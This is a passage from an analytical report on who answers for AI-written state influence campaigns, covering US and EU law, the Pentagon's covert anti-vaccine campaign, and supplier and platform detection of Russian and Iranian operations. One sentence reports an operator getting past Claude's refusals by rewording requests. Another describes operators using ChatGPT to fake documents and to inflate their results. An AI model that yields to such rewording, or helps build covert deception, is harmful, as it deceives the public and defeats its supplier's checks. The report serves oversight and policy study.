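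A green "cleared" mark beside a message is similar, since it shows that the checker found nothing, not that the message is true. The press officer who cleared 200 messages in an hour had 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to read one of any length, let alone look up patrol times. If the ministry dismisses her and keeps the system, she is a moral crumple zone. The log could help her defend herself, because the approval times that an auditor uses to catch careless reviewers also show how little time her employer gave her. It is fair to judge her by whether a careful person with her time and information would have caught the error. Blaming a reviewer would be reasonable if they had four minutes and the patrol schedule and still approved the promise.

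"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where most people agreed that humans should keep it but not on what it was. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
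- **Tracing:** at least one person in its design or use understands what the system can do, and also accepts that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

The coastguard's system fails the tracking condition. The ministry had a good reason not to promise a rescue time it could not guarantee, but the system did not respond to that reason. A system trained only to shift beliefs would fail more badly, because its reward does not depend on whether the promise is true, and adding an approver would not fix this.

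The tracing condition probably fails too. The press officer knows that a false promise could kill someone but not how often the model invents things, while the engineer knows the model but may never have considered that someone could drown. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want both kinds of understanding in one person, so the ministry would have to train an official in the system's faults or have an engineer take part in decisions about content. A system could meet both conditions without anyone reviewing messages before they go out, if its limits worked and somebody who understood them had taken responsibility for them.

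This makes meaningful human control the most useful of the three ideas for designing a campaign, but it is less useful when the officials themselves want to deceive. A system that spreads a lie on orders responds very well to its users' reasons, and an investigator can trace the lie to the person who gave the order. One could exclude a wish to deceive because it is not a relevant *moral* reason, but then somebody outside the office has to decide which reasons count. In the United States, Congress is responsible for much of that work.

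### The chain in US law

In December 2019, Congress created a senior post to oversee this work. Section 397 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, requires the Secretary of Defense to designate a principal adviser to oversee policy, planning, staff and technology across all the department's information operations. The section does not mention AI or require the adviser to approve any message.

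Congress had reason to want one person in charge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its watchdog, found in 2019 that the Pentagon's top policy official held most of the oversight duties but had not carried out some of them. GAO's *Information Environment* (2021) reports that this official delegated the duties to another official, whose main work was special operations and counterterrorism. The department disagreed with GAO's recommendations, but Congress put several related provisions into law. The new post could easily have the same weakness, because the Secretary must choose the adviser from among officials who already hold another Senate-confirmed job.

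Commanders decide on particular campaigns. The head of a combatant command, such as the one for the Pacific, approves a military information support operations (MISO) plan. The President or the Secretary authorises clandestine military information operations, which the department does not intend to acknowledge. The 2019 law also classes these clandestine operations as "traditional military activity", which keeps them outside the legal definition of covert action. They therefore do not need the written presidential finding that a similar CIA campaign would need.

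Section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in December 2022, requires notices and an annual report on military information support operations (MISO). A 2019 law introduced quarterly briefings. The notices, report and briefings all go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| What the department must provide | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of a new MISO plan, or a change in a plan's scope | Within 48 hours after it takes effect | Objectives, audience, methods, personnel, funding, expected duration and outcome |
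| Briefing on significant operations, including all clandestine ones | Every quarter | Operations by command, legal authority, work with other agencies |
| Report on all MISO plans | Within 90 days after the end of the financial year | Responsible commands, objectives, audiences, means of distribution, costs |

The committees can ask questions and cut funding, but they cannot stop a plan before it starts because they receive notice only afterwards. The law does not require the department to give them the messages, the number sent or the share that were false. A notice must describe the "tactics, techniques, and procedures", which might include the use of AI, but the law does not specify this.

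The phrase "change in scope" is also unclear. If a command replaced 20 writers with an AI system that sent a hundred times as many messages to the same audience for the same purpose, its lawyers could argue that the scope had not changed. Congress could settle this with one sentence requiring notice whenever a command starts sending AI-written messages or stops approving each one.

In January 2021 Congress amended the 2019 law to make the department designate a body, separate from the units that run or support its information operations, to assess the impact of those operations. That body could also check whether messages were true, but its legal task is to measure impact. In 2022 Congress ordered an inventory of the parts of the department that run influence operations online, which suggests it was not sure anyone had a complete list.

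Ambassadors have limited power over these messages. The adviser must issue policies that ensure "adequate coordination" with the State Department, but Section 397 does not require the department's consent. A separate law gives an ambassador authority over the US government's civilian staff in a country, but not over personnel under a regional military commander. A team writing from Florida is also outside the country. An embassy could usefully comment on the audience and the list of approved claims. It couldn't comment on each live reply, so any objections need to be written into the rules before the campaign begins.

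These provisions are the law as published in August 2025. Section 397 still directs the adviser to coordinate with the head of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which closed in December 2024, so at least one requirement can no longer be carried out as written.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for AI in general. Its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) summarises the ministry's work on governance, risk management, training and accountabilities for its uses of AI. The American adviser answers for information operations in general. Neither role includes specific responsibility for an AI-written influence message, so the people who hold such posts would have to agree on who answers for it.

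### When the message reaches Americans

US law treats messages that influence Americans more strictly than messages that influence foreigners. Section 398 bans spending on any clandestine military information support operation that is "designed to influence" US political processes or policies, the opinions of US persons, or media that American organisations produce for US persons. Under Section 397, the adviser must also run a risk management process to limit Americans' exposure to information meant only for foreign audiences.

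Accidental exposure, usually called spillover, therefore does not break the ban. Public posts cross borders, and private messages can reach the wrong people too. Suppose a command's AI system writes to 100,000 accounts that post in Tagalog, and 3% of them belong to Americans. A filter that recognises 90% of the Americans would still leave 300 of them in the audience. A filter based on location would also miss Americans who live in Manila. The 2019 law protects them too, because it takes its definition of a US person from surveillance law, which covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are.

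AI makes the word "designed" harder to apply. A system given the goal of changing opinion in Manila might find that Filipinos trust their relatives in California most, and start writing to those relatives. No official planned that, so the command could say it had not designed the operation to influence Americans. An opposing lawyer could reply that the operation's design includes whatever the system does in pursuit of its goal. The text of the law supports either reading, which creates a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. A command can avoid the dispute by barring the system from contacting Americans, testing whether the restriction holds, and halting the system when it does not.

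Public diplomacy has looser rules on domestic exposure. Since the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012, the State Department has been allowed to publish material abroad that Americans may also see, but it still may not spend money to influence opinion at home. This exposure is easier to defend because an American who comes across an embassy's post can see who wrote it.

### A contract and a vaccine

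Two earlier cases show how the American chain has worked in practice. Neither involved generative AI.

In January 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a contract for web-based military information support operations (MISO). Its report, *Army Contracting Command-Redstone and Space and Missile Defense Command Need to Improve*, concluded that the two Army commands in the title needed to oversee the contract better. When a contractor writes the messages, a command decides what they should achieve, while contracting staff check that the government gets what it paid for. A contracting officer may know how many posts the company owed and whether it delivered them, but not whether they were true or well translated. The people who could judge the posts may have no authority over the company. An AI supplier would add another firm, which may have no contract with the government.

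The inspector general first issued this audit as a classified document and has since released it. Before the release, the public could see from the title that oversight had been poor, but not how. The title explained fairly little, though most influence work gets even less explanation.

In other reviews, the DoD Office of Inspector General found inadequate contract oversight in Iraq, including contracts that did not properly separate the audiences for MISO from those for public affairs. A company with such a contract could reuse text written to influence Iraqis in material for the press, which Americans read. The reviews also found that the department had followed the rules on information operations, and on hiring contractors for them, in some areas.

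The campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine is the more serious case. Reuters revealed it in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), which drew partly on interviews with former officials. From spring 2020 to mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to cast doubt on Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign spread the claim that the vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law therefore forbade them.

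According to Reuters, at least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the military's anti-vaccine messages, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time for them. They could not stop them. In 2019, the Secretary of Defense had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia. The White House banned the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, after social media executives had complained.

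The main contractor was General Dynamics IT. A Pentagon review criticised it for sloppy work that did too little to hide where the accounts came from. The company's business did not obviously suffer. Reuters reported that in February 2024 it won a new $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services.

The Pentagon told the Philippine government that it had questioned the safety and effectiveness of Sinovac's vaccine in messages to Filipinos, and admitted "some missteps" in its Covid messaging. Reuters reported this in July 2024, about three years after the campaign ended. The department said it had greatly improved its oversight since 2022. But a senior defence official who confirmed the campaign to Reuters declined to give details, and outsiders can hardly determine who ran which accounts when the operators set out to hide it. A complete log of an AI campaign would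 at least let the department prove which messages it had sent.

Responsibility in this case was clear in principle, since people wrote the posts, commanders approved the campaign, and officials warned them. But an explanation came years late, and only after journalists had exposed the campaign. No commander is publicly known to have faced consequences. Any Filipinos whom the messages persuaded to refuse the vaccine bore the harm along with their families, though nobody has measured how many there were. Secrecy and the objectors' lack of power were enough to prevent accountability without any unpredictable machine, so fixing the responsibility gap would not have prevented this failure.

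Congress had required quarterly briefings on all clandestine information operations since December 2019, months before the campaign began. Under the 48-hour notice requirement, which came later, the committees would now learn of such a campaign's audience and objectives within days. But the notice might still describe the aim as countering Chinese influence and not mention vaccines.

### Oversight of the Pentagon's AI

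An AI influence system would also come under the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how well the department runs the programme. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads it and gives guidance, while the services and commands must carry it out.

That office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts in February 2026, Military Times reports, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan were incomplete in April. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each of the three staff. The three are not supposed to check every system themselves, but they can't give much help to those who do.

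The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers had other priorities. It still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, although DoD's 2022 plan required one. At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times, and GAO's findings support his complaint.

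Between June and August 2025, GAO also surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Four of the ten said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

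These answers may be less bad than they look. GAO's review director explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some of the projects were at an early stage. It is reasonable not to know yet how a prototype will be monitored. The principles also come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Nine of the ten organisations had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies. GAO cautions that ten chosen cases cannot represent the whole department.

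The survey also contains little direct information about influence work. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary in the Russian newspaper AiF, describes most of the projects, and none of those is an influence tool. They include systems for spotting drones from armoured vehicles, finding military sites in satellite images and helping small Marine units make decisions. US Special Operations Command, which has asked for AI agents to run MISO, took part with software that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together.

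GAO's findings matter for influence work mainly because the same thinly staffed office would support it. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts two complaints from the survey that would also be especially relevant to this work. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where planners would presumably run a covert campaign. The Air Force reported that it could not see enough of how suppliers' proprietary models worked, including their data, so its officers might struggle to meet the tracing condition even if they wanted to.

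The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to judge. Its leaders' priorities are a better reason to doubt that it will act. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That view is defensible for some weapons programmes in a race with China, but harder to defend for messages, because a false one can damage the trust that the campaign is supposed to build.

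### Owning what an agent does

Amy Ritualo, the State Department's acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that employees must understand that the actions and outcomes of AI agents "are owned by them". FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026) reports that she also wants systems to monitor what decisions an agent makes and why. The department will not let agents make foreign policy decisions, though they may help test policies.

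This closes the responsibility gap by decree, since somebody is responsible for every outcome. It is also a useful warning to staff who might otherwise blame the software. But it could create moral crumple zones if the department makes people responsible without giving them the time, information or authority to prevent mistakes. The monitoring that Ritualo describes would help, as long as it records the agent's instructions and sources and does not rely on the agent's own account of its reasons.

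The statement expresses an intention but sets no rules. The department was still exploring AI agents, and its main example was arranging the moves of thousands of diplomats who change posts every two or three years. If an agent books the wrong school for a diplomat's child, the diplomat can spot and correct the mistake, but a person who supervises an agent's conversations with foreign citizens may never hear about a false promise. The ban on foreign policy decisions would also need to be defined more clearly. An agent that tells a fisherman where the disputed boundary lies has arguably stated the neighbouring country's foreign policy, even if nobody asked it to decide anything.

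Responsibility would be fairer if the department divided it by what each person controls. In the coastguard case, the official who set the daily volume would answer for the number of false messages expected from the measured error rate. The press officer would answer for mistakes that a careful reader could have caught in the time available, and the contractor for missing logs or faults it concealed. The minister would answer to parliament for the decision to run the campaign and for compensating the drowned man's family, who have no reason to care which of the others was at fault.

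## Disclosure and checks by companies, platforms and other states

Dividing responsibility fairly inside a government does little good if the government keeps the whole campaign secret. The office that sends the messages may then also keep the logs, pick the auditors and decide what others can see. The public learned of the vaccine campaign in the Philippines only from journalists. Outsiders therefore have to do some of the checking. Recipients can help if they know who is writing to them. The company that supplies the AI model, the platforms that carry the messages and the governments of the countries where they arrive can also help.

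### What an AI label does to persuasion

A label on the coastguard's message could show a skipper that AI wrote it, or that the neighbouring government sent it. Either can be true without the other. An embassy can sign a post that AI wrote, and an intelligence service can pay a person to write under a false name. The government's name probably matters more to the skipper because it shows whose interests the message serves, but the experiments below test only the AI label.

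Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, if at all. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The text was the same in each case. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

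Messages with the AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than messages with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less persuasive than messages with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Either difference could be due to chance. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, so these results were not due to people ignoring the labels.

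The experiment can't rule out that the AI label makes a message moderately less persuasive, by 1.73 points or 18% of the average effect. Older participants responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. The conditions also favoured the label, which described the AI as an expert. The researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand and chosen topics on which few people have firm views. Fishing crews who have heard that the coastguard turns boats away, by contrast, have firm views. Participants read only one message, so the experiment doesn't show how a label would affect a conversation.

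The same result weakens the case for using labels to protect people. If readers believe the label and are persuaded anyway, being informed has not made them more careful.

### What people think of the sender

People may accept an argument from an AI and still think less of the organisation that sent it. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Each participant then read about a campaign that took a different position from theirs and wanted to talk. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would either inform people or openly try to persuade them.

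The table gives the differences in points on 7-point scales, with the US first. A dagger marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Measure | AI instead of a human | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02† / −0.03† | −0.18† / −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom of opinion | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
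| Intention to avoid future campaigns | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.40 |

Using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect at least as large as that of admitting an intention to persuade. Yet people were just as willing to talk to the AI as to a human, so a ministry that looked only at how many people replied to its chatbot would miss the damage to its reputation.

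In Britain, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade partly overlapped, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected them to reinforce each other. AI use worsened people's view of the organisation there by about 0.63 points when the campaign was informational and 0.33 when it was persuasive. In the US, the overlap was too small to distinguish from chance. In both countries, the AI penalty was larger among people who consider AI risky.

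These participants only imagined the contact, and nobody measured whether their beliefs changed. Gallegos and colleagues measured beliefs but not trust in a sender. Together, the studies suggest that a ministry that labels its AI messages will persuade people about as well as before but lose some goodwill. For an evacuation notice, the label is well worth using despite that loss. The coastguard has more to lose, because it wants the crews to trust it next year, when most of the persuasive effect will have worn off. Nobody has measured how long the loss of goodwill lasts.

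Still, these findings weaken the case against disclosing the use of AI. There is little evidence that an AI label would ruin a campaign, and people would probably think even less of a ministry if they discovered that it had hidden its use of AI. Neither study tested the effect of naming a foreign government, which could be much larger. But public diplomacy names the government anyway, so disclosing the use of AI would add only the effect of the AI label.

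Covert campaigns, by contrast, fail once they are disclosed. An AI label on an invented fisherman's account would reveal that he does not exist. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) considered making AI systems identify themselves, along with bans, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be airtight. A sender who lies about his identity will also leave off the label, so covert campaigns call for checks that work without the sender's cooperation.

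### What AI companies forbid

The company that supplies the model can set conditions on its use, even for a secret customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to run fake personas or news outlets, to conceal who sponsors messages meant to influence public opinion, or to spread content through sites that falsely appear independent. It also forbids building tools for such campaigns. A military campaign under false names would break several of these rules, though an embassy could post accurate messages under its own name without breaking any.

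This version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited this activity, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Some other changes matter more. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas under the old text it could act when it learned of one. The new policy also drops automated publishing from the list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure of AI. An embassy could therefore have Claude publish posts that nobody has read or labelled as AI-written without breaking the high-risk rules, though a bot still may not claim to be human.

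The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's earlier published exceptions kept the ban on disinformation campaigns for such customers. The current clause does not list which bans a contract can relax, so people abroad can't tell whether the ban on hidden sponsorship applies to a particular army.

OpenAI also prohibits covert influence operations and fake social media profiles, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

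A company that enforces its limits against its own government can be penalized for it. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had refused requests from contractors to federal law enforcement because they involved surveillance. Officials complained that its terms were vague and suspected it of enforcing them selectively. *Change record* (ConductAtlas, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither dispute was about influence campaigns, but a supplier that expects this treatment has a reason to make its contracts more permissive, and a government that dislikes the limits can look for another supplier.

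### Two campaigns that OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, reports that the company banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America, which it named "Dark Clark", and an Iranian campaign, which it named "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Its local recruits interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research, not AI text. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

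KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one report of a trick in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

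The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thinks a company may have run the campaign for a client, but could not identify it.

OpenAI rated both campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation spreads. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes ratings of Category 5 for the Russian campaign, the first that OpenAI had disrupted at that level, and Category 4 for the Iranian one. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese operation, built on short comments and cartoons, that reached only Category 1. The Iranian campaign's own social media comments also drew little engagement, but stories did better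 when real outlets carried them.

The internal reports helped expose the Russian campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators were taking a shortcut, as many people do with AI, and that it helped get them caught. This means OpenAI found its highest-impact campaign largely through those reports. If the operators had written them without AI, they could have run the front organisation, and perhaps fooled the same schools, with much less risk of OpenAI noticing.

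The memos are also unreliable evidence. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says internal reports used misleading calculations that inflated the campaigns' results. A government that relied on its staff's reports to audit its own campaign would face the same problem and have less reason to look for it.

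OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities. It did not disclose how many accounts it banned, so outsiders can't judge how much of either campaign it saw. A ban also doesn't remove articles already online, and the Iranian ones had been appearing for about 15 months.

### What suppliers miss

An AI supplier can connect material that looks unrelated to outsiders. In February 2025 OpenAI linked tweets to articles in Latin American newspapers because one user had written both with ChatGPT. Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways* quotes OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that the company could not have made the connection otherwise.

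But a supplier sees only what passes through its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several companies' models. Anthropic found that the man in Bangladesh who produced invented news had rotated through 29 accounts. When Claude refused some of the requests from the Malaysian platform's operator, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election-related prompts, half of which were harmful. Such scores should be read with caution, because a determined operator will not stop at the first refusal.

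Suppliers also choose which actors to look for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the company's task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". A Pentagon campaign aimed at Filipinos would not fit that description, although it would break a ban on covert influence operations. Anthropic's case against officials of the United Arab Emirates, a partner of the United States, suggests that suppliers sometimes look at friendly states too. Exposing its own government would still be risky for a company, especially if that government is also a customer.

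The largest gap in supplier checks is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private computers. The developer never sees the prompts and has no account to ban. Its licence may forbid deception, but the developer is unlikely to learn of a violation unless somebody else finds it. An army may also want such a model to keep its drafts secret. Supplier checks therefore work best against careless operators and those who need the strongest commercial models.

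### What platforms can see and remove

Social media companies can see where an account logs in, when it posts and which other accounts it works with, but not the prompts. Which model wrote the text, if any, doesn't matter to them. Their rules apply to anyone who opens an account, including a government's operators.

In the Iranian case, location information on X and Instagram exposed one of the fake journalists, and both accounts appeared to be suspended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). More careful operators could have disguised their location. The Iranian state bodies that Anthropic caught used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through another country.

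In 2022 Twitter and Meta also removed accounts that researchers then linked to the US military's Central Command. But X removed the accounts from the vaccine campaign only after Reuters asked about them, years after the campaign ended. Removing accounts stops further posts but does not correct what people have already read.

AI probably makes the platforms' job harder. Platforms can easily match identical posts, but when a system writes a different post for every account, they can only look at the timing and the technical traces. They can't read end-to-end encrypted messages unless a recipient reports them, so a live conversation with a fisherman on WhatsApp would be hard to catch. Platforms would also have had little reason to remove the Social Research Center, which had real employees doing real research.

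### What European law requires

A receiving state can require disclosure by law. The European Union has done this with two laws that roughly match the two kinds of label. The AI Act covers disclosing the use of AI, and Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, covers disclosing the sponsor.

| Rule | In force since | What it requires | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, chatbots | 2 August 2026 | The system's provider must design it so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
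| AI Act, published text | 2 August 2026 | Whoever uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must say so | The same, and text that a person has reviewed and somebody takes editorial responsibility for |
| Political advertising | 10 October 2025 | Advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor | Most messages that aren't designed to influence a vote or a law |

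The AI Act also covers organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. If the fishing crews lived in an EU country, the coastguard's chatbot would have to make clear that it is an AI. The ministry's public posts about rescues might not need a label if a press officer reviewed them and the ministry took editorial responsibility. In effect, the law lets a sender of public posts choose between disclosure and human approval. That is sensible if the officer checks the posts carefully, but clearing 200 in an hour could defeat the purpose of the exemption.

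The security exemption depends on what the system is for, not on who runs it, so a contractor that writes covert messages for an army could also be exempt. If the army shared its system with the foreign ministry, the system would no longer serve only military purposes, and the ministry could not rely on the exemption. Even where the Act applies, a European regulator would find it much easier to fine a company than a foreign state, which would probably claim immunity.

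The advertising rules would apply to advertisements the ministry bought to sway a referendum on a fishing treaty, but not to the coastguard's messages about rescues. In the three months before such a vote, the regulation also bars advertising firms from selling political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU, with narrow exceptions. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU altogether before the rules took effect. This prevents open senders from buying such advertisements from either company, but it barely affects covert senders, who can post from fake accounts instead.

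If a navy ran the coastguard campaign in secret on its own copy of an open-weight model, the supplier could not see it and the AI Act would not cover it. Platforms might still notice the accounts. Otherwise, the campaign would be exposed only if journalists, researchers, the host country's intelligence service or a suspicious skipper who had received the messages uncovered it.
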